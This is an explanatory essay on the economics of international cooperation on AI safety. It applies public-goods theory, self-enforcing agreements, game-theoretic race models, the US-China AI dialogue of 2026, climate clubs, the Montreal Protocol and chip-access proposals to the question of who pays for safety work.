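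Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules with subjects who moved in sequence. As the theory predicts, free riding was lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot.

### Where AI safety fits

In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods into five categories. Three correspond to Hirshleifer's rules, though Barrett calls the sum "aggregate effort" and best shot "single best effort". The other two are mutual restraint, where countries must refrain from doing something, and coordination, where they must do the same thing.

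In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Wulfsohn (2016) applied this taxonomy to safe superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and benefits everybody. Blomquist and colleagues later assigned parts of AI safety to three of the categories. The last column below combines their placements with Wulfsohn's.

| Barrett's category | Example | Hard to enforce? | Placement in AI safety |
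|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Defence against asteroids | Not normally | Technical breakthroughs |
| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | Yes, unless it needs only coordination | Basic safeguards and monitoring in every jurisdiction |
| Aggregate effort | Limiting climate change | Yes | Standards for assessing safety |
| Mutual restraint | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes | Not racing, and not seizing the benefits for one group |
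| Coordination | Standards for measuring time | No, once enough countries take part | No placement |

Wulfsohn separated the technical problems, such as giving an AI system the right values and keeping it under control, from the political ones. He classed the technical problems as single best effort. Some country would probably find it worthwhile to solve them on its own, so he expected a substantial attempt if there were no race. He worried more that a government might use superintelligence to benefit its own country or political allies, and that fear of this would push rivals to put speed before safety. Preventing both problems requires mutual restraint.

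The essay assumes that governments lead AI development, though Wulfsohn acknowledged that companies led it at the time, as they still do. A company gives less weight than a government does to harm to the public, so its *v* for safety may be lower, which would weaken the optimistic half of his argument for companies acting alone.

#### Research breakthroughs

Blomquist and colleagues agree with Wulfsohn about technical breakthroughs. Their example is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified. Once one team has a working method, a worse method from another team adds little. But nobody knows in advance which team will succeed. If three independent projects each have a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%, so it can be worth paying for several even though the world needs only one result.

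A lot of research also advances by small, cumulative steps. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says it is unclear what mix of incremental and fundamental work AI safety will involve in the future. It expects an undersupply of exploratory research in particular, because it has large upfront costs and benefits that spread to others.

The best-shot rule describes the discovery of a safety method better than its use. A solution found in one laboratory makes the world much safer only if other developers apply it. The preventable incidents described in the Singapore Consensus suggest that adoption is sometimes harder than discovery.

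#### Testing capacity

Whether testing needs many contributors seems to depend on its purpose. One competent tester may be enough to warn about a particular model, as Britain did about Mythos. Covering every important model and every kind of risk depends more on the sum of all the institutes' work, because each can take on work that the others haven't done. If governments don't trust one another's results and all test the same model for the same danger, they spend more without learning much more.

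Standards for testing are harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues treat developing them as an aggregate effort, like controlling the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Barrett's table lists technical standards, such as those for oil tankers, cars and time, under coordination, where enforcement is easy. Whether a voluntary framework can work depends partly on which classification is right.

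Both placements can be right at different stages. Agreeing on a common way to report test scores is a coordination problem, since each institute gains from using the same format as the others. A rule that delays a model's release until it passes is costly to follow, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may move to places with lighter rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists certain risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where even competitors have common interests. This makes voluntary cooperation on methods plausible, though less so for costly obligations based on those methods.

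#### Containing dangerous models

Containment looks like the clearest weakest-link problem. If several developers hold similar models that could help someone build a biological weapon, and one of them lets its model leak, the others' good security no longer protects anyone from that model. Blomquist and colleagues argue on similar grounds for basic safety capabilities wherever people develop or deploy AI.

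The number of links is uncertain, however, because a state where nobody builds or stores such models can hardly leak one. If only States A, B and C host advanced developers, the best voluntary level of security rises from 10 to 20, the most that State C is willing to provide. But the efficient level rises to about 77, because only three states now bear the cost while all ten still benefit, so the voluntary level falls further short of it than before.

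Safety may also not depend entirely on the state that does the least. Repairing software or stockpiling vaccines can limit the damage after a leak, so other states' efforts still help. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) studies such "weaker-link" goods and finds that self-enforcing arrangements can leave the parties better off than any equilibrium they would reach by acting separately.

A more serious objection is that the weakest-link rule assumes a state whose partners all supply 10 units wants to match them. In a race, a state whose rivals slow down may see a chance to win and speed up. Safety then still depends on the least cautious state, but each state has a much weaker incentive to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has this structure in its model of two competing AI firms. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved ahead of what safety research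 can handle, so one firm's caution achieves little if the other keeps racing.

Racing can also undo some of the benefit of developers' safety work, much as State A's cutback undoes State B's gift. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for a prize and share the risk of catastrophe. When safety work becomes more effective, the laboratories race faster. In the cases it reports, this cancels 26–34% of the safety gain, so the improvement still reduces risk. The exact figures depend on how the model is calibrated.

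Wulfsohn suggested that a taboo might restrain the race, as one has helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons since 1945. He thought this possible if all the powers involved understood the danger equally well, perhaps with the help of a treaty. The comparison is imperfect because a government might be able to hide a research project, but not a nuclear attack.

### When voluntary payment produces something

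In the ten-state example, at least one state is certain to pay because the logarithm makes the first units very valuable. Real projects may need a large sum before they produce anything useful, like the $100 million set of tests that no country in the earlier example would build alone. Under the sum and best-shot rules, some of a non-excludable good is therefore supplied, but too little, when at least one party values the smallest useful amount at more than its cost.

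Much AI safety work is cheap enough for one state to find worthwhile on its own. A government can test one model or fund one research team for a modest sum, and a country with a lot to lose from an accident may do this whatever others do. A state is less likely to find it worthwhile to fund a large research programme alone when results take years. Under the weakest-link rule, every state that forms a link must find the minimum contribution worthwhile, or someone else must pay for those that don't. Where the good is restraint, none may be supplied voluntarily if each party would rather race whatever its rivals do.

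Even when a good passes the test, its supply can depend on politics in a single paying state. If a new government in State A cared much less about AI risk and State A's *v* fell from 100 to 30, State B would become the largest beneficiary and start to pay. The total would drop from 100 to 40, even though the other nine states valued safety as much as before.

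## When an agreement without an outside enforcer holds together

A government that has agreed to help pay for shared safety tests can change its mind, and no higher authority can make it pay. The agreement lasts only if each member prefers keeping it to leaving or cheating. Economists call an agreement that meets this condition self-enforcing. They developed most of the theory to explain environmental treaties, and its central result is that self-enforcing agreements tend either to have few members or to require little of them. But this result depends heavily on what members expect of one another, and it is weaker when there are only two parties.

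### Why only four states out of twenty cooperate

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two models of treaties that no third party can enforce. In both models, when many countries shared the resource, a treaty achieved little more than no cooperation would have.

Models of this kind usually apply two conditions. An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these conditions to a 1983 paper on price-fixing cartels. Cartels have the same difficulty as treaties, since a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without cutting its own output.

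Suppose there are 20 identical states. Each can contribute 1 unit to shared safety work, which gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit worth 0.3 units. A state that contributes alone loses 0.7 units, so none will. If all 20 contribute, each gains 20 × 0.3 − 1 = 5 units.

Suppose *k* of them form an agreement. The usual assumption is that members do whatever is best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A contribution is worth 0.3 × *k* to the members combined and costs 1, so members contribute only if there are at least four of them. Each member then gets 0.3 × *k* − 1, and each outsider gets 0.3 × *k*.

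| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (nobody contributes) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | no outsiders | 5.7 |

An agreement of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would lose 0.1 each by carrying on, so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing. No outsider wants to join either, because a fifth member would get 0.5 and an outsider already gets 1.2. With five or more members, anyone can leave without stopping the others, and would gain 0.7 by doing so. The four members and 16 outsiders get a total benefit of 20, compared with 100 under full cooperation.

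The stable number is the smallest whole number greater than 1 divided by the benefit, and it doesn't depend on how many states there are. With 100 states, four would still cooperate and 96 would free-ride. More elaborate models give similar results. According to Grabisch and colleagues, the early papers found that two or three countries would typically join, and a 2006 paper found a maximum of four under the cost and benefit functions that economists use most often.

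Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is also often hardest when it would achieve the most. If each contribution gave every state only 0.06, the stable agreement would have 17 members and capture 85% of the possible gain, but full cooperation would be worth only 0.2 to each state. When each contribution brings larger benefits, the agreement is smaller because fewer members are enough to make contributing worthwhile, and the other states can leave it to them.

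These states are identical, unlike real ones. Four members would be a poor result for a climate treaty but might include every state that hosts a leading AI developer. An agreement among them could cover most of the dangerous models, although the members would still supply too little safety. But unequal states don't necessarily do better. Grabisch and colleagues describe a 2013 model in which large coalitions were stable only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good, so the agreement grew but emissions hardly fell.

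### Minimum participation clauses

Negotiators can try to remove the option of relying on the others. Under a minimum participation clause, an agreement takes effect only when a set number of states have joined. (Assurance contracts apply the same idea to money, since pledges fall due only if enough people make them.)

Suppose the clause requires all 20 states. If the other 19 have joined, the last one gets 5 by joining and nothing by refusing. If some other state has already refused, a state loses nothing by joining because the agreement won't take effect. Each state therefore has good reason to join, and the clause seems to solve the problem.

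But if one state refuses anyway, the other 19 would get nothing by honouring the clause and 4.7 each by signing a new agreement that left it out. A state that expects them to sign a new agreement will refuse to join, since it would get 5.7 as the only outsider. Barrett points out that governments can and often do renegotiate. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, renegotiated it several times in about ten years. A clause requiring four members would be believable, because three would lose by going ahead without a fourth, but those four would have cooperated without the clause.

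The clause may still work if renegotiation is slow. If the figures above are yearly benefits and the 19 need one year to replace the agreement, the state that refused loses 5 in that year and gains 0.7 in each later year. It therefore needs more than seven years to come out ahead, so a government that expects to be in office for four years might join.

States may also stay because they expect one departure to cause others. Grabisch and colleagues credit a 2006 paper by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis with modelling countries that look ahead in this way. In the 20-state example, a member of an eight-state agreement gets 1.4. If it left, the remaining seven would get 1.1 each, and they would want to leave too, since an outsider gets 1.2 once the agreement has shrunk to four. The first state to leave would also end up with 1.2 instead of 1.4, so it stays. Agreements of 12, 16 and 20 states are stable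 for the same reason. A state that left the full agreement would expect three more to follow, which would leave it with 4.8 instead of 5.

Full cooperation can therefore be self-enforcing without any clause, though by a small margin. It fails if a single state believes that the other 19 would stay together after it left. Some economists instead assume that any departure would destroy the agreement, which makes full cooperation easy to sustain. The optimistic and pessimistic models differ mainly in what they assume states expect to happen after a departure, and there is hardly any experience with AI agreements to show which assumption is right.

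Grabisch and colleagues also find that the stable coalition can be larger when members lose something by leaving. In the example, any loss above 0.7 would keep every member in. It wouldn't attract outsiders, though, and might even deter them. In a voluntary framework, a departing member would have to lose something automatically, such as its reputation or a benefit reserved for members.

### What high compliance means

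Barrett distinguishes participation from compliance. A state has to comply only with treaties it belongs to, and it can usually leave. Canada, for instance, withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A treaty can therefore have a good compliance record partly because states that would have broken it left instead.

Participation in a treaty is harder to enforce than compliance. The most a member can gain by cheating is what it would gain by leaving and contributing nothing, so a credible penalty large enough to keep it in the treaty will also deter it from cheating. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a new climate treaty would have to enforce both participation and compliance.

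States seem to keep most of their treaty promises, although few treaties specify a punishment for breaking them. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took this record as a sign that enforcement is mostly unnecessary. They argued that states generally intend to do what they agreed to, and that failures usually result from a lack of money or expertise or from unclear rules. They recommended helping states comply and clarifying the rules, and thought threats may be counterproductive.

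Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that compliance is high because most agreements require little. If governments sign only what they were willing to do anyway, they will keep their promises without any threat, and their compliance doesn't show how they would treat a promise that was hard to keep.

The 20-state example can produce perfect compliance of this kind. Suppose a state loses 0.2 in reputation if it stays out of the agreement or cheats on it. An agreement requiring a full contribution from all 20 would fail, because a state saves 0.7 by withholding one. If the agreement required only a quarter of a contribution, a state would save 0.175 by withholding it, less than the 0.2 it would lose. All 20 would join and comply, and each would gain 1.25 out of a possible 5.

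Barrett calls such a treaty "broad but shallow". Every state joins and complies, but each one free rides by doing too little. The treaty can still be the better choice. In the example, it produces a total benefit of 25, compared with 20 from the four states that contribute fully.

A high compliance rate can't settle the dispute, since both sides predict it. Other evidence might:

- **What members would have done without the agreement.** If they behave much like similar states that never joined, the agreement asked for little. The comparison is imperfect, because states that already planned to change are the most likely to join.
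- **Who breaks the rules.** Chayes and Chayes would expect failures mostly among governments with few resources, or where the rules are vague. If rich governments break clear rules when these become expensive, that supports Downs and colleagues.
- **What restores compliance.** Money and technical help should work if the trouble is a lack of capacity, but a state that finds cheating profitable will need a penalty.
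- **What happens when costs rise unexpectedly after signing.** This is probably the best test, because governments couldn't have taken the higher cost into account when they chose which agreement to sign.

Single cases are hard to interpret. When Russia threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett writes that the trade threat worked. This looks like evidence for penalties, though Russia's economy was in deep trouble in the 1990s, so a lack of capacity may also have contributed to the problem. Barrett considers both sides' analyses incomplete because they either ignore participation or treat it as the same as compliance.

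An AI developer that was already going to publish a safety plan could keep its Seoul commitment with almost no change to what it did. Observers would learn more from whether the developer delayed a profitable model when its own plan required a delay.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

How much enforcement an agreement needs depends on what each party would do if it trusted the others to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting no matter what the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each party prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the others to. Trust alone can solve an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires changing the rewards or penalties.

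Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed this choice for two competing AI companies. To cooperate means to keep investment in safety at an acceptable level, and to defect means to let it fall. Let *p* be the chance that the other company cooperates. A company should cooperate if:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

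Here *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. Cooperation becomes more attractive as *p* rises (which Askell and colleagues call high trust), *a* rises (shared upside), *b* rises (low exposure), *c* falls (low advantage) and *d* falls (shared downside). They write that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but that some changes solve only the assurance game.

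They model cooperation as all or nothing, although a company can invest more or less in safety. They also assume that companies defect on purpose and understand each other's actions perfectly. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. They thought responsible development might be a collective action problem, but didn't claim to know how severe it would be.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows that small changes in the assumptions can change which game the parties are playing. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Two parties each decide whether to start this process. A party that starts it gains 1, and the process causes expected damage of *r* to both parties. The table gives one party's payoff under three sets of assumptions.

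| Assumption | Both hold back (*a*) | Holds back alone (*b*) | Goes ahead alone (*c*) | Both go ahead (*d*) | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage adds up, *r* = 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Damage adds up, *r* = 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | Each holds back regardless |
| Damage doesn't add up, *r* = 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Assurance game |

If the damage from two processes adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both parties benefit when both go ahead, and above 1, going ahead hurts even the party that does it. If two processes are no more dangerous than one, perhaps because either would be enough to destroy everything, the game is never a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, when *r* is above 1, each party holds back only if it expects the other to.

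Askell and colleagues' condition shows how much trust this requires. In the assurance version, a party should hold back if *p*, the probability it assigns to the other holding back, is greater than 1/*r*, where *r* is the ratio of expected damage to benefit. So *p* must be above two-thirds if *r* is 1.5, but only above 10% if *r* is 10. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions about damage.

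Restraint follows the sum rule when the damage from each party adds up, but it is a weakest-link good when one reckless party can cause the damage alone. People who disagree about whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma are therefore partly disagreeing about how the danger arises.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a catastrophe that harms both states, unless it paused. The model also includes the size of one state's lead, how much worse it is to come second, and how uncertain the result is. The harm from losing control, *C*, is measured against a value of 1 for winning safely.

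Depending on these quantities, the states may both pause, both race, or play an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In a fourth case, the state in front pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. In the model, two level states with low uncertainty and no payoff for the loser both race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they play an assurance game, and above that each pauses even if the other races.

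The model supports only the conclusion that fear of a catastrophe could make a pause serve each state's own interests. It doesn't establish that governments are near that point. The 15% figure is the paper's own estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers. The model also assumes that the two states decide only once and that both know the true value of *C*. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence.

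Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing summit declarations and new testing institutes among other evidence. Downs and colleagues' objection applies here too. Signing a declaration requires little of a government, so it is weak evidence that the government would give up a lead in AI.

### Paying for shared work and holding back development

All three models are about restraint or caution in a race, and their conclusions don't transfer directly to paying for shared safety work. The main difference is that paying alone leaves a state much less exposed, in Askell and colleagues' sense, than holding back alone. A state that pauses while its rival races may lose military or economic power. If it instead pays for safety tests and its rival pays nothing, it loses some money and its rival gets the results for free, but it still has the tests.

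States can start shared work more easily when they risk less, but trust alone won't stop free riding. State A's partners paid nothing because they could rely on it to pay. Ordinary funding is therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma, except where one state values the work enough to pay for it alone.

Some funding decisions are assurance games. If a shared test centre can open only with equal payments from ten states, and nobody can cover a missing payment, each state gains by paying if it expects the other nine to pay. Projects that would still produce something useful with nine payments lack this incentive. The clause requiring all 20 states has the same weakness.

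In the models of restraint, a large enough potential catastrophe can make both parties want to stop. In the voluntary contribution game, greater danger makes the party that benefits most buy more safety work, but the others may still pay nothing.

### Two parties: the United States and China

Cooperation is easier to sustain between two parties that deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that every year each of two states can make a contribution that costs it 1 and gives each state 0.6. Each gets 0.2 if both contribute, but a state that cheats by not contributing when the other does gets 0.6. They could agree that a cheater must contribute alone for one year before normal cooperation resumes. During that year the other state gets 0.6 instead of the usual 0.2, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. The cheater loses 0.4 that year but gets 0.2 every year afterwards, so it will accept the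 penalty if it values next year's benefits at least two-thirds as much as this year's.

The same penalty would be hard to apply among the 20 states. If 19 of them punished one cheater by not contributing, each would get 0.3 that year instead of 5, so all 19 would prefer to forgive the cheater. Barrett writes that full cooperation may be impossible to sustain among three or more parties once they can renegotiate.

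The United States and China are therefore a favourable case in this respect, provided each can see what the other does and both expect to keep dealing with each other. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game with a single round. The threat of a later penalty wouldn't deter a side that expected to win permanently.

The United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. They held the first session during trade talks in September. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed this in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for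 warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version of these terms.

The agreement left most of the details open. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would trigger a warning, or what information each side would provide. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most the US-China relationship could bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

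On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such exchanges would be the closest the dialogue has come to shared safety work, though exchanging methods costs much less than paying for tests.

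Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. In the same week the US tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

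The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). The press does not seem to have reported whether it took place. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in Miami in December, and their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

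So far the dialogue has required little of either side, and both governments gain if a warning prevents one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack. That is much closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, so the talks could go well without showing that either country would pay for shared tests or slow its own developers. Keeping the military promise could require more sacrifice, but the public account of it comes from Bessent, who mentioned no way of checking that it is kept.

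The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Both steps are burdensome. If Washington then warned Beijing about an embarrassing failure at an American laboratory that it could have kept secret, the warning would suggest that the agreement had changed American behaviour.

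## Tying contributions to benefits that can be withheld

A state that leaves a safety agreement still benefits from whatever the remaining members publish. Negotiators can't change that, but they can tie the agreement to something a departing state would lose, such as access to its partners' markets, advanced AI chips, the newest models or licences for patented technology. Political scientists call this issue linkage. The argument against voluntary frameworks doesn't rule it out, because members who can't withhold safety from outsiders may still be able to withhold other benefits.

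### How large the withheld benefit has to be

In the 20-state example, contributing costs a state 1 unit and brings it 0.3, so it saves 0.7 by leaving an agreement that the others will keep going. Suppose members also give one another a benefit worth *L*, such as easier trade, and deny it to outsiders. In an agreement with *k* members:

a member gets 0.3 × *k* − 1 + *L*

a member that leaves gets 0.3 × (*k* − 1)

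A state gets *L* − 0.7 more by staying in the agreement than by leaving, whatever the agreement's size. If *L* is 0.8, a member of the full agreement gets 5.8 and would get 5.7 by leaving, so all 20 stay. If *L* is exactly 0.7, staying and leaving give the same payoff. Unlike a penalty for leaving, the benefit also attracts outsiders, who gain 0.1 by joining when *L* is 0.8.

The benefit needed to keep a state in the agreement rises with the size of the contribution. If the agreement required two units from each state, a state would save 1.4 by leaving, and a benefit worth 0.8 would no longer be enough to make it stay.

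Access to a club's markets is also worth more when the club has more members. Suppose an outsider loses 0.06 from each member's trade barriers. The last outsider would face barriers from 19 states and lose 1.14, so it would join. With only four members, an outsider would lose 0.24 and do better by staying out. A club of 13 or more would therefore grow until it included everybody, while a club of 11 or fewer would shrink to the four states that would have cooperated anyway. Real states differ in size, so a few members with very large markets might get a club past this tipping point.

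The threat must also be credible, which depends mostly on what it costs the states that carry it out. Suppose shutting out a state that has left costs each of the other 19 states 0.1 in lost trade. If the pressure brings the state back, each of them regains 0.3, so the group gains by applying it. But any 18 of them can apply enough pressure, so each state would rather keep trading and leave the punishment to the others. Punishing free riders is then itself a public good, and states can free ride on it. Governments can avoid this problem by choosing a penalty that benefits whoever imposes it, or by also penalising members that refuse to take part.

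### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the American economist William Nordhaus proposed that a club of countries each keep a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, through a tax or a permit system, and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. This penalty can benefit the members that impose it. A large market can gain from a small tariff at foreigners' expense, because some foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers.

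Nordhaus calls this an external penalty because it uses a trading relationship unrelated to the climate. Cutting one's own contributions in response to a free rider is an internal penalty, and it hurts the states that impose it. He also considered taxing imports by their carbon content, but found that this did little to make countries join. For instance, American coal-fired power stations emit a great deal, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a carbon tax at foreign borders would hardly affect them.

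Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions and uses data for 2011. Each region considers only its own welfare, weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the reduced climate damage and the effect on its trade. The model then searches for a stable club, in which no region or group of regions would do better by joining or leaving. He tested 44 combinations of four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates, from 0% to 10%.

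| Minimum carbon price, per ton | Without a tariff | With a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | No region joins | All regions join at about 2% or more |
| $50 | No region joins | The club captures over 90% of the possible gain at 5% or more |
| $100 | No region joins | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

In one of Nordhaus's examples, the carbon price is $25, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4% tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion a year in trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion by joining and taxing the remaining outsiders. After subtracting the $8.2 billion, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out. Much of that incentive would disappear as the club grew, because there would be fewer outsiders to tax. But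 a country would still lose by being the only outsider, and Nordhaus estimates that loss at about $10 billion a year for the United States with a 2% tariff.

The club is harder to sustain at $100 because the tariff costs an outsider the same as before, while membership costs much more. A large region that would choose a price of $10 on its own has to raise it to $100, and each further cut in emissions is more expensive than the last. An AI club might therefore need only a modest penalty to get its members to document their safety tests, but would need a far larger one to get them to delay profitable models.

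The regions with the most to lose from cutting emissions were the least likely to join. Across the 40 combinations that included a tariff, Canada joined in 88%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa, which has a carbon-intensive economy, in 45%.

Nordhaus offers these results as an extended example, not a draft treaty. He assumes that outsiders don't retaliate and leaves out the possibility that damage becomes catastrophic beyond some threshold, which many people consider the main danger from AI. Comparable estimates of what AI safety would cost each country don't seem to exist, so the model's logic is more useful here than its tariff rates.

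### Trade restrictions and money in the Montreal Protocol

Countries have used trade restrictions to protect a global public good at least once, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to restrict trade in those chemicals, and in certain products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. In a paper written when 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, the OECD called this use of trade restrictions novel and listed the financing mechanism among the treaty's main innovations.

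Through the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, richer members help poorer ones pay for the change to safer chemicals. According to *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change*, a law journal article, the Fund was a response to developing countries that hesitated to ratify because they worried about the resources they would need. The treaty also commits richer members to transferring substitute technologies to poorer ones on favourable terms.

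Analysts disagree about which of the two did more. Nordhaus cites Barrett's review of treaties, which found that very few had made countries invest much more in a global public good than they would have anyway. The review also found that the successful treaties included external penalties. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Polluting the Protocol* (2024) instead says the Fund has underpinned the treaty's success since 1991. The agency is a campaign group and was arguing against paying for ozone protection through carbon trading, so it had a reason to stress the Fund's success.

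The order of events doesn't show whether the Fund or the trade restrictions mattered more to China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed to create the Fund, which suggests that money was important. But most large economies had joined by then, so the trade restrictions had also become more costly for countries still outside.

It is also possible that neither would have worked alone. In the 20-state example, a state would save 0.7 by leaving the agreement. Neither trade losses of 0.4 nor a subsidy of 0.4 would be enough to keep it in, but together they are worth 0.8. Removing either would break the agreement, so it would make little sense to ask which one was responsible for its success.

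If everyone joins, members never have to impose the trade restrictions, whereas a fund costs more with each poor country that signs up, and the rich members have to agree on who pays. Nordhaus left such payments out of his model because they can destabilise an agreement. For example, if three regions split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can do better by taking 110 each and leaving 80 for the third, which then has a reason to propose another split. But the Montreal Protocol has made payments for decades and kept its members, so this instability isn't inevitable.

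### What the proposals for AI would withhold

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted agreed minimum standards for civilian AI and was able to enforce them on its own developers. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other things needed to build AI. Each member, rather than the organisation, would impose these restrictions through its own trade laws.

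International aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards, and national governments enforce them. The US regulator can ban airlines from countries that don't meet the standards, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they do. Trager and colleagues also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they caution that its effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

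These precedents are encouraging, but withholding benefits would probably work less well for AI. A country wants its own aircraft to be safe whatever other countries do, and its airlines need to land abroad. A government that believed it could win a race to build powerful AI would have more to gain from staying outside an AI safety agreement.

To address free riding on punishment, Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Members would then enforce the rules by default, and would have to act together to avoid doing so. Trager and colleagues admit that such a strict agreement would take more political will to found, and that a key market's departure could lead other members to leave. The rule itself creates this risk, because it would require the remaining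 members to cut off trade with the country that had left.

The organisation would need a common standard to certify, and governments are far from having one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. They disagree even about which models to cover, and only the European Union and South Korea define the class by a property of the model combined with a numerical threshold. The Financial Action Task Force offers a partial solution, because it assesses whether a country's system achieves certain outcomes, which countries can reach through different laws. To use this approach for AI, somebody would still have to define the outcomes.

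#### Chips

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes making access to advanced AI chips the main incentive. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most advanced AI. He argues that the concentrated supply chain makes this practical. Only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas six to 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled goods that could help build a nuclear weapon.

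*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes a stricter version in which members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to any country outside the treaty. The draft cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports of nuclear technology, as a precedent.

#### A coalition of democracies

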